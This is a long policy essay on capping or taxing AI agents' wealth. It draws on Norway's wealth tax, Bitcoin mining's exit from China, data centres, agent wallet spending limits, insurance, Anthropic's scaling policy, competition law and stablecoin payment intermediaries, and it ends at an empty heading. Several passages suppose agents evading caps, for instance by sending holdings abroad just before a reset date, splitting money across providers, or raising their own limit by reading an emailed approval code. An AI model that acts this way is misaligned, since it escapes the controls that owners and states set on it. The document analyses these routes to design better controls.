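Norwegians responded far more strongly than the Scandinavian average would suggest when Norway raised its top wealth tax rate in 2022, though only from 0.85% to 1.1%. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that the share of affected households emigrating rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in the year of the reform. Some of them may have brought forward a move they had already planned. About 40% of the households that left owned firms, and the revenues of those firms fell by 12.6% compared with firms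 whose owners stayed.

Sources differ on how Norway's wealth-tax increase affected revenue. *Norway’s wealth tax*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that the increase lost the government $594 million in tax revenue, when it had hoped to gain $146 million. *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (The Local, 2025) gives finance ministry figures showing that wealth-tax revenue rose from 27 billion kroner in 2022 to an estimated 34 billion in 2025. *Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (Reuters, 2025) puts wealth-tax revenue at 0.6% of national output. These claims could both be true if the think tank's figure includes other taxes that the emigrants would have paid. Rising revenue also doesn't show that the departures cost the government little, since a wealth tax brings in more whenever share prices go up.

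Working with Norwegians' *Norway's Wealth Tax, Explained* gives a more direct figure, though second-hand. The emigrants avoid about 0.77 billion kroner a year in wealth tax, a little over 2% of what the tax raises. The share is so small partly because about 690,000 people pay the tax. If a few dozen owners controlled most of the AI agents in a country, revenue from a levy on agents would depend much more on each owner's decisions.

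The same source reports that people who emigrated from Norway in 2022 took an estimated 134 billion kroner of untaxed gains with them. The government tightened its rules on such gains that year, and the figure fell to 8 billion in 2023. Part of the drop must come from people having left early to beat the change, but it fits Zucman's (2023) argument in *Globalisation, taxation and inequality* that how easily wealth moves depends on how governments design wealth taxes. Europe's old wealth taxes stopped when a taxpayer moved abroad, which encouraged people to leave. Zucman suggests that a country keep taxing long-term residents for 10 or 15 years after they emigrate, with a credit for the tax they pay in their new home. A state could also keep taxing the owners of AI agents after they leave.

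Owners who stay can still hide assets. Zucman and his co-authors matched property records from Dubai with Norwegian tax returns and found 227 Norwegian tax residents who owned homes there, only 66 of whom had declared them. People who buy property in Dubai may be unusually keen to avoid tax, so we can't infer from this how the average Norwegian behaves. But judging a levy only by how many people emigrate would miss this kind of concealment.

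People who emigrate leave behind a house, friends and perhaps a school, but an AI-run company has no such ties. The 2% estimate is therefore useful for a levy attached to the human owner, but much too low for one that applies only to the company.

### Machines that left China

Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of a large amount of computing having to leave one country at once, and it relies on physical equipment, which should be the hardest thing to move. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses in a race to add the next entry to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner receives new coins. The machines' combined capacity can be estimated from how fast the network finds correct guesses. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance collected location data on the machines from several large mining pools, which are groups of miners who share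 their winnings.

China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2019 and about 44% in May 2021, when the government began its crackdown. By July, the Cambridge data showed none there. World capacity fell by about half between May and early July, but as miners were forced to relocate, it returned to its old level by around December, about seven months after the crackdown began.

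The United States gained most. Its share rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Kazakhstan has cheap coal power and borders China. Its share rose from 8% to 18% by August 2021, then fell to 13% as the country ran short of electricity.

In September 2021 China reappeared in the data with 22% of world mining capacity, and it still had 21% in January 2022. Miners could not have rebuilt that much in a month, and the Cambridge researchers thought that many had never stopped and had spent the summer hiding their location with foreign proxy servers. The earlier figure of zero was therefore probably false. By January, China seems to have had about half its pre-ban capacity.

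About half of the mining continued secretly in China, and growth abroad made up for the rest. These proportions are rough, because some of that growth would have happened anyway and the pools in the sample covered less than half of the network. Still, a powerful state's total ban reduced mining in China but did not lastingly reduce it worldwide, even though the machines use conspicuous amounts of electricity. A government that only wanted the machines off its own grid could call that a partial success.

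### What holds AI computing in place

A Bitcoin miner needs cheap power and a modest internet connection, and can run in a shipping container. It can also switch off for an afternoon without causing problems. A large AI data centre is much harder to re-create because it needs thousands of expensive chips with fast links between them, heavy cooling, and as much electricity as a city, all at one site.

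Electricity is the slowest part of moving computing to another state. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. American export controls also restrict where companies may send the most advanced chips, so an owner may be unable to ship them to the state with the lowest levy.

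Contracts can also discourage an owner from moving. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. If an operator reserved 100 megawatts for 12 years and left after two, it would still have to pay for 85 megawatts for another ten years. Regulators wanted to protect households from the cost of unused power lines, but the rule also makes it expensive to leave.

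Even without such a contract, moving chips that are already running rarely makes sense. Suppose an owner has $1 billion of chips in a state with a 4% levy on hardware. If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, the owner pays $40 million in the first year, $28 million in the second and about $133 million over the chips' whole life. To cover the loss of value and a 3% return, the chips have to earn at least $330 million in the first year, so leaving them in a warehouse for five months of that year would cost the owner more than the lifetime levy.

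Trammell and Patel would reply that the owner doesn't need to move anything, because the chips will soon be obsolete and their replacements can be installed elsewhere. That is right if electricity is available elsewhere. As long as new grid connections take years, a building that already has one is valuable, and its owner has good reason to put the new chips there and pay the levy. This constraint should weaken as other states build power stations and lines. A levy on computing hardware therefore looks fairly safe for several years and less so after that. Owners would probably start building new sites elsewhere before they left their old ones.

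All this applies to whoever owns the data centre. An agent that rents its computing power can switch to a provider in another country within minutes, if that provider has room. If foreign data centres are full, the agent has to outbid another customer, who may then rent the machines it left. No hardware has to move in either case. Agents could therefore avoid a cap on those running in one state's data centres, though switching providers would not avoid a levy on the data centres themselves.

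Faivre and Cen also expect taxes on data centres to encourage firms to train and run models in another state or country, and they think coordinated taxes would reduce this. They consider taxing the use of AI safer because customers are harder to relocate than computing. But a tax on access to other companies' models gives a firm a reason to build its own, and a tax on rented computing gives it a reason to buy a data centre.

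They offer arguments but do not estimate how much capital or computing would leave. Virginia may soon provide some evidence, since its lawmakers recently approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Economists would still have to separate the tax's effect from that of Virginia's crowded grid, which also gives developers a reason to build elsewhere.

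### Which of these an agent's holdings resemble

An agent will probably hold mostly money, digital assets, software and claims on other companies. These are more like a multinational's paper profits than like factories or families, because the agent can transfer them to a related company abroad and keep using them while its owner and customers stay put. The evidence on profit shifting is therefore the most relevant, and also the least encouraging for a state acting alone. The main exception is hardware that the agent's company owns outright.

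The comparison probably understates the problem in one respect. A multinational that books profit in Ireland may have trouble spending it at home without paying tax, but an agent can spend money from a foreign wallet almost anywhere, so it gives up little by keeping its wealth abroad. The comparison overstates the problem in another respect, because shifted profits still appear in the whole group's accounts. A state that limited an owner's combined holdings could count those profits if it could get the accounts.

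How much capital leaves also depends on which limit the state chooses. A levy takes only a small share of holdings each year. If moving money abroad and keeping it hidden costs 5% of the sum, a 2% annual levy would have to last about three years before the move saved money. Some holdings would leave, and the state would keep collecting the levy on the rest, much as Norway does with its wealth tax.

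Under a cap, the owner has no such reason to hesitate over money above the limit. If the state confiscates the surplus, the owner would readily pay 5% to save all of it. The owner has less reason to do so if they may take the surplus out of the agent and invest it elsewhere. A cap is a threshold, and Faivre and Cen note that firms tend to react abruptly to thresholds, by relocating or restructuring instead of adjusting a little.

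An agent can avoid a reset by keeping its holdings out of sight on the reset date alone, and none of the tax evidence measures this weakness well. In the example at the start, an agent had $800 just before a reset to $100. It could send $700 to a foreign company the day before and take it back the day after. The Norwegian rush of 2022 shows that wealthy people will act ahead of a deadline even when they have to emigrate to do it, and a bank transfer is much easier. A state could reset on random dates or use average holdings over the year, but it would then need continuous records of the agent's accounts.

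A state acting alone would do best to make human owners responsible for everything their agents hold, in any country, and to keep them responsible for some years after they emigrate. Transferring money to a sister company would then not change an owner's legal duty, and to leave the state's reach, owners would have to move abroad themselves. The Scandinavian evidence suggests that few would. The undeclared homes in Dubai suggest that more would hide their agents' assets instead, and whether they succeeded would depend on what banks and wallet providers reported to the tax office.

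## Do firms that limit their own agents lose business?

A firm can limit its own agents without waiting for a state to act, but its customers can leave far more easily than a state's taxpayers can. Someone who dislikes a wallet provider's cap can open an account with a rival, without having to emigrate or re-register a company. How many would switch depends on how much they lose from the limit and whom it protects.

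### What restraint can cost

Some firms build agents, others provide the accounts and wallets that agents pay from, and many more use agents to trade or run their operations. A cap on agents' holdings would affect each group of firms differently.

Imagine a wallet provider with 100 customers. Ninety-five have agents that hold $50,000 each, and five have agents that hold $5 million each. If the provider caps every agent at $1 million, the cap affects only those five customers. But if the provider earns a percentage of the money in its wallets, it loses about two thirds of its income even if all five stay, because total holdings fall from $29.75 million to $9.75 million. If it instead charges everyone the same subscription and the five leave, it loses 5% of its income. A firm that builds agents and sells them by subscription would similarly lose little, unless the customers with the richest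 agents also buy the most computing power.

A firm owns the money its agents control. If it caps how much they can hold, it can move the excess into its own treasury and have people manage it, so the cap costs only the difference between what the agents and the people would earn with that money. The cost is almost nothing if the agents pay invoices. If they trade better than the firm's human traders, it could be most of the profit, and a rival whose agents reinvest everything would grow faster. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts this pressure across whole economies.

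Limits also slow agents down. When Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets, it complained that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Coinbase was selling a way to avoid those approvals, but it also advertised caps on what an agent could spend.

### Why customers might want limits

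Owners have good reason to cap an agent's spending, because they usually pay for its mistakes. American courts attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, so a contract it makes may bind a business even though no human reviewed it, as the commentary on Mondaq warns. Instructions such as "maximize yield" leave a great deal to the agent's discretion. With a spending limit, the owner at least knows how much the agent can lose before somebody notices.

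Banks have a similar interest wherever they must refund fraudulent payments. They may also dislike agents that can move large deposits to another bank in seconds. Insurers pay for some of the losses, so they too should prefer agents that cannot lose much.

Some evidence suggests that customers worry about AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another survey, more than 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. A commentator in PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* expected adoption to depend on whether the controls were strong enough for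 developers and institutions.

None of this evidence compares sales of limited agents with sales of unlimited ones, so we can't tell from it whether a provider that removed its caps would gain or lose customers. It does make it plausible that *some* limits attract business.

### Who gets the benefit

Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that holds $500,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fraudster tricks it into emptying the account. If the agent can spend only $5,000 a day and the owner checks the account daily, the fraudster gets at most $5,000. The expected loss falls from $5,000 a year to $50. Even if slower payments cost the owner $1,000 a year, the cap saves $3,950 a year, so the owner will want it even if no law requires it.

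Now suppose the agent has a 1% chance of doing $500,000 of damage to other people, who could collect only $20,000 from the company that runs it. A cap that reduced the damage to $5,000 would bring the same total benefit as before, but it would reduce the company's expected bill only from $200 to $50. The company would have to give up $1,000 of business to save $150, so it will refuse the cap.

A cap on holdings meant to stop agents from becoming powerful is even harder to sell, because the owner profits from the agent's wealth but shares the danger with everyone else. An owner who fears that the agent will stop obeying might still want to limit its holdings, since a disobedient agent with money could harm its owner most. But that owner could withdraw the money regularly instead of setting a formal cap.

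### The limits in agent payment products

Spending limits are already common enough that providers advertise them. On its *Agentic Wallets* page, Coinbase promises "Smart Guardrails" that cap spending per session and per transaction. Coinbase's documentation for agent payments explains how such controls work, as do *Custom policies* from Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, and *Spend limits* from Cobo, which provides wallets for digital assets.

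| Provider | What it limits | Who sets the limit | How the limit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Spending per call and per session | The user, in the wallet's settings | The user can change it, but the agent cannot |
| Circle | Transfers per transaction, day, week and month | The customer | Circle emails a one-time code to confirm the change |
| Cobo | The value of each operation, among other limits | Whoever submits the "pact", a set of rules for the agent | Not after the pact takes effect |

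How well a spending limit protects the owner depends on how it is set up. Circle's emailed code stops an agent from raising its own limit only if the agent can't read that inbox, and many people give agents access to their email. Coinbase's cap per session limits total spending only if the number of sessions is also limited. At $50 a session, 20 sessions a day would come to $1,000. Circle's daily, weekly and monthly caps avoid that problem. They also stop an agent from getting around the cap per transaction by splitting a large payment into small ones.

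Cobo refuses any operation above its cap. An approval threshold is less strict, because the agent makes small payments alone and asks a person about large ones, but the agent then has to wait, which was Coinbase's complaint. Permissions can also expire, and a session cap has a similar effect if the allowance lapses when the session ends. These companies' documentation does not show how common expiry dates and approval thresholds are across the whole market, which includes card networks and ordinary payment firms.

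In Coinbase's and Circle's products, the customer sets the cap on the agent and can raise it as soon as it gets in the way.

All these limits also apply to the money an agent sends out, not the money it accumulates. If an agent earns $3,000 a day and may spend only $1,000, it accumulates $730,000 in a year, which would make it richer than an agent that spent everything it earned. Coinbase comes closer to limiting accumulation by letting only the user add funds through its purchase service and by stopping the agent from sending money to arbitrary addresses. These rules prevent an agent from draining the owner's bank account into its wallet or passing the money to an accomplice, but they don't cap the wallet's balance.

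### What insurers want to know

Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it sat in ordinary policies that never mentioned AI. The report's lead author works for a company that certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that critics have questioned the report's warnings because the company stands to gain from demand for specialist cover.

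Insurers are now making their terms on AI explicit, often by excluding it. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an American industry body, has let them leave generative AI out of general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that other insurers are narrowing their cover in less obvious places, such as definitions and application questions. Companies can buy separate AI liability policies, which cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year and pay out at most $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Those maximums do not limit what an agent may own.

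Insurers have reason to ask about an agent's powers before they sell such a policy. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, and whether it has rate limits and restricted access. They also mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, see private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes. *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, published by Insurance Business, reports that insurers are watching agents' permissions and the safeguards that apply before an agent acts.

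The security vendor Adversa AI reports that the insurer QBE recommends controls including usage caps and spending limits. But QBE's guidance concerns thieves who hijack a company's AI account and run up its bill, and it is advice rather than a policy term.

Insurers could reward limits by charging less for safer agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that one flat price does the opposite. In its calculations, customers whose agents process documents or automate web tasks subsidise riskier financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then drop their insurance. The paper also proposes that agents with open-ended tasks should not get ordinary cover until they have narrower roles or explicit caps, unless public institutions take on the risk. It is unclear whether any insurer already gives a discount for a spending cap.

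Even with such discounts, insurers would have little reason to limit agents' wealth. An agent that gathers $10 million and harms nobody costs its insurer nothing. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for a different problem, in which one fault causes losses for many policyholders at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at those companies. They also expect that governments will have to cover the largest disasters. Private insurers would therefore leave out most of the dangers that might justify a cap for society's sake.

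### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause

If customers and insurers don't demand a limit, a firm could still adopt one on principle. The closest recent test of such a promise involved developing AI models rather than limiting what agents hold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pause developing or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment with one that depends on its competitors.

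Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk depends on every developer, and if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
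- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic did not promise to pause in the ordinary case between these, in which a rival is close behind and less careful. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps both conditions but adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

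The change was smaller than it first appears, and it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that an earlier version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments, though it had let people believe they were more binding. According to Williams and Freund, the main difference is that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards and would relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

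This is good evidence that rivalry weakens voluntary commitments, but it does not show how much a firm loses by keeping them. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was reacting to a loss it expected. A developer that pauses also risks more than a wallet provider that caps holdings. The developer might fall behind in the technology, while the wallet provider loses some large accounts and can win them back by lifting the cap.

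Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A provider that had promised to cap its richest customers' agents would have a similar reason to treat each agent as a separate customer, or not to ask who owned the agents.

### Why firms cannot simply agree on a cap

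Firms could try to solve the problem by agreeing on the same cap, but competition law makes that risky. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit production, markets or investment. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among wallet providers to refuse large agent accounts would look a lot like an agreement to restrict what they sell.

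An agreement between providers to cap their agents' wealth might be illegal even if its purpose is good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. European law is more open to such agreements. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because customers would save on electricity. Providers would find it harder to show that a cap on agents' wealth benefits their customers, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Each provider may normally adopt a cap on its own, but without any assurance that the others will do the same.

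Providers would still have an incentive to break a lawful agreement. Suppose five providers have equal shares of a market, and a tenth of each one's business comes from customers who want more than the cap allows. If all five comply and lose those customers, each goes from 20% of the original market to 18%. If one secretly drops the cap and attracts all of those customers, it has 28%. A new company outside the agreement could take the same customers openly.

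Agents built on openly available models weaken such a pact further. Anyone can download one and run an agent on their own or rented computers, outside the developer's control. The owner would still need somewhere to keep the money, so an agreement among payment companies would bind more agents than one among developers.

### What a standard or a legal duty would change

A published standard would let firms prove that their agents had certain limits, and let customers and insurers insist on them. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. It tested products and certified those that passed. Shops and insurers came to expect its mark, although no general law required it. Building codes later made some of its standards compulsory. In 1996 it published a standard for a device that detects dangerous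 electrical arcs, and in 1999 the American electrical code began to require the device. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements may have contributed.

The comparison works well for spending limits, because insurers had to replace property destroyed by fire, much as an owner or insurer has to replace money that an agent loses to fraud. It works less well for a cap on holdings, because insurers don't have to pay a claim when agents in general become too rich. AIUC-1, an existing standard for agents from the company behind Trout and colleagues' report, focuses on security, safety and reliability. A cap on holdings would be a strange addition to it unless customers or a government asked for one.

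A legal duty on every firm in a market would remove the main commercial penalty for restraint, since no competitor there could lawfully offer a higher cap. It would bind new companies as well as old ones. Rivals would not need an agreement with each other, and they are usually allowed to lobby together for a law even where they could not agree on the same rule themselves. Anthropic takes a similar view of model development. It thinks third parties should probably judge the safety of all the leading developers, and it wants countries to align their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

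The law could also address a gap that no single firm can close, because each provider sees only its own accounts. If five providers each cap a customer at $1 million, one owner can hold $5 million across them without any provider breaking its promise. Reid and colleagues find that some gaps in the control of agents are beyond both individual organisations and voluntary coalitions. Any cap on an owner's total needs a shared registry, and the law could require every provider to report to it. Legislators would probably want to spare small firms the cost of reporting, but if they exempted small providers, an owner could evade the cap by dividing $5 million among 50 of them.

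## How well does control through payment and computing companies work?

A law that made every wallet provider enforce a cap would require private companies to police their own customers, as banks and card networks have long done. Cowen and Pearson, Rajagopalan and Broughel would all extend this role to the intermediaries that AI agents need in order to act, such as banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers and cloud providers. There is little experience of using this approach with agents, but a good deal of using it against counterfeit goods, online gambling and unsafe ships.

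### What makes a company a useful point of control

An intermediary is a good point of control if it passes four tests:

- There are few companies like it, so officials have few to supervise.
- Its customers would find it hard to replace.
- It can see the activity that the state wants to limit.
- It has staff, assets or a licence within reach of the state's law.

A company that many others depend on may still be a poor point of control if they can easily replace what it provides. In 2011 a group of computer scientists bought goods advertised in spam email and recorded which companies the sellers depended on. A single Russian registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised addresses, but a seller can replace a web address within minutes for a few dollars. Payments were even more concentrated, with three banks serving the sites behind more than 95%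 of the spam, and banks were much harder to replace. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), the follow-up to that study, reports that a seller who lost its bank could spend weeks finding another and could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds.

If companies under orders handle a share *c* of some activity, and a fraction *w* of their business moves to companies under no such orders, the orders still cover *c*(1 − *w*) of the total. For example, orders to a registrar with 40% of the market cover nothing once all its customers leave. Three banks with 95% of the market could lose a third of their business, and the orders would still cover about 63% of the total.

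Some intermediaries exercise control without being ordered to. Broughel notes that a handful of email providers now handle most inboxes and ended up policing spam through their filters. They had a commercial reason, since their users hate spam. Wallet providers have little commercial reason to cap their customers' holdings.

### Cutting off sellers of counterfeit goods

Soon after the 2011 study, companies began to exploit the weakness it had found. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a website and report the purchase to the card network. The network traced the payment to the seller's bank and told the bank to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations for about two years by making purchases of their own. Each time a seller stopped using one of its bank accounts, they noted what happened to the next purchase:

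| Next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually made the seller change banks, and the share of sellers who could no longer take payments at all barely rose. The results differed by product, however. After a complaint, 38% of next purchases failed for counterfeit software but only 13% for medicines, compared with 18% without a complaint. These percentages are rough because they are based on 16 software accounts and 32 medicine accounts.

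The software campaign worked better because one manufacturer pursued every seller and then each new account the seller opened. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, identified the company as Microsoft and reported that 90% of the counterfeit-software programs had closed. The campaign against medicines was less thorough, but he thought it still had a significant effect.

Sellers could change banks, but they could not easily do without Visa and MasterCard. One large online pharmacy had received over 95% of its revenue through card networks, and sellers of counterfeit software had little success with other payment methods. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) reports a similar result for a service that attacked websites for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch.

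The pressure also made the remaining trade harder to detect. In 2010, sellers described close to 90% of their medicine sales correctly to the card network. By 2012 almost half the descriptions were false, and in the last two months of the study nearly 70% were.

An AI-run company that sells to the public would be in much the same position as these sellers, because its customers would rather buy from someone else than learn a new way to pay. That constraint disappears when the buyer is also a program, because a program has no habits and can use any payment method that both sides accept.

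A cap is also harder to police than a ban on counterfeits. With one purchase and a few tens of dollars, an investigator could prove that a website sold fake software and find its bank. A purchase from an AI-run company would identify one of its banks but not show what the company held there or anywhere else.

### Gambling sites and ships

In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets, and told regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments. PartyGaming, a publicly traded company that earned most of its revenue from Americans, left the US market almost at once. Some private companies stayed, and in 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest poker sites that still served Americans.

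By industry estimates, Americans spent around $6 billion a year on online gambling before the law. The American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body, estimated that Americans spent about $2.6 billion on offshore sites in 2012. These figures come from different sources, and the casinos had an interest in showing that a problem remained. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about two fifths of the spending continued.

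Gamblers had a stronger reason to persist than people looking for cheap software, because most of them had no lawful website to turn to. Owners whose agents reach a cap would also have a strong reason to persist. The companies with the most to lose in court left first, and their customers went to less cautious rivals.

Shipping offers a more encouraging example. A shipowner can register a vessel in a state with lax rules, but the vessel still has to enter ports to load and unload. Inspectors there can board it, whatever its flag, and detain it until the owner repairs any serious defects. Under the Paris Memorandum, an arrangement among European states and Canada, inspectors detained more than 9% of the ships they inspected in 2000 and about 4% in 2023.

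The Paris group also ranks flags and inspects ships from the lowest-ranked ones more often. Shipowners who use a lax flag therefore lose more time to inspections, which gives the registering state a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, have spent years on the list of best performers. If cloud providers and banks checked companies from careless registers more often, a haven for AI-run companies might have the same reason to tighten its rules.

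Detentions may have fallen partly because substandard ships went elsewhere. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers who ask few questions. The comparison is also weaker for a cap than for a safety rule, because an inspector can see a rusted hull by going aboard but can't learn an owner's total holdings by inspecting a single agent.

### How agents pay in 2026

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes two kinds of payment. An agent that books someone's flight makes an ordinary consumer purchase and can use a card. An agent that buys a single database query from another program may owe less than a cent, far less than the fixed fee on a card payment. For such purchases, agents mostly use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

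Card networks are adapting their cards to agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token and verifies that the buyer has authorised the agent. The shop and the card's issuing bank can both tell that an agent is paying. A related product records what the buyer intended. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026), Mastercard's chief executive said the market was in its "early days" and volumes were not yet significant.

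The most widely used system for direct machine payments is x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed. A purchase goes like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with a price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay that amount in a stablecoin.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee.
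5. The server delivers the forecast.

The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, can also settle payments in ordinary money. It handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026.

Anyone can see x402 payments on public blockchains, yet estimates of their value differ widely. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count, based on payments on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase. Merit Systems, a firm that indexes these systems, gives its own count in *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026). ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* reports a count by Keyrock, a crypto trading firm.

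| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa, leaving out known fake and test payments | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| ForkLog, all agent payments on blockchains | May 2025 to April 2026 | over 176 million | over $73 million |
| Merit Systems | To 1 July 2026 | 185.9 million | Average payment about 7 cents |

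Much of the disagreement is about which payments to count. Because a facilitator covers the fee, anyone can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. Three wallets made 27 million payments, nearly all to themselves, and stopped within two seconds of one another in November 2025. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments on Base were fictitious, because the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money never left a closed circle. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, most of which shared a funder, and only 15% reached anyone else.

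Only about $188,000 could be shown to have come from independent customers paying known services. At most $20.3 million could not be shown to be fictitious, so the total value of genuine payments lies somewhere between those two figures.

Payments by AI agents may be growing quickly. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* (2026) cites a count, published in September, of 66.3 million stablecoin payments in 90 days. But payments in the busiest week of the year totaled only about $368,000, or four cents each. Even $73 million in a year is small beside the $2.5 trillion that moved in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, in the second quarter of 2026 (FXC Intelligence, 2026).

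All these counts measure spending, so they can't be used to work out how much agents have accumulated. An agent that keeps $5 million in a wallet and buys nothing through x402 appears in none of them.

### How concentrated the companies are

Although the sums are small, agents' direct payments depend on very few companies. Circle (2026) reported that 99.3% of the value of x402 payments moved in USDC. One facilitator handles about 64% of the payments on Base. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that Coinbase was far ahead of every other facilitator in the last three months of 2025, with 77 million transactions. Only 7% of the servers in that study worked with more than one facilitator.

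The facilitator is still a weak point of control because its service is simple and others already offer it. Ling and colleagues counted 30 facilitators on Base. If the largest refused to serve unregistered agents and half of those it refused moved to a rival, the refusal would affect only 32% of unregistered agents' activity.

The token's issuer is harder to replace, at least while sellers expect USDC. But agents could store their wealth in something else. USDC makes up 99% of x402 payments but only 27% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to FXC Intelligence. Some rivals may soon compete more strongly for agents' payments too. In June 2026, more than 140 companies, including Visa, Mastercard and Coinbase, announced a shared stablecoin called Open USD, which Merit Systems expected to launch later that year.

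The table applies the four tests to each kind of intermediary:

| | Few companies? | Hard to replace? | Able to see the activity? | Within reach of the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | No, there are thousands | Fairly, for businesses that banks consider risky | Balances and owners, but only of their own customers | Yes, in the states that license them |
| Card networks | Yes, two dominate in Western countries | Yes, for sales to the public | Payments, and increasingly whether an agent made them, but not savings | Yes, above all in the United States |
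| Stablecoin issuers | Yes, for direct machine payments | For payments, but less so for savings | Every balance in their own token, but often not the owner | Yes for Circle, less so for foreign issuers |
| Cloud providers | Three have roughly 60% of the world market | Only for agents that need a lot of computing power | How much computing a customer uses, but not what the agent owns | Yes for the largest, which are American |

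Enforcing a cap requires knowing an agent's total holdings, which no payment or computing company can see. Even a stablecoin issuer, which can see every wallet that holds its token, may not know which wallets belong to the same agent.

Public blockchains offer some help in catching an owner who divides money among many agents, because investigators may be able to link wallets by who funded them. On the Base blockchain, the 112 most active paying wallets made just over half of all payments. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets, mainly by who had funded them, three operators accounted for that share. But these operators had no cap to escape, so they had little reason to hide the links between their wallets.

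Agents funded from the same source can also have different owners. Suppose a wallet company sends $5,000 each to the agents of 1,000 separate customers. On the blockchain, this may look the same as one owner splitting $5 million among 1,000 agents. Ling and colleagues therefore don't treat a common funder as proof of common control. If a state did so when enforcing a $1 million cap, it would punish 1,000 customers who had complied.

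### What stablecoin issuers can freeze

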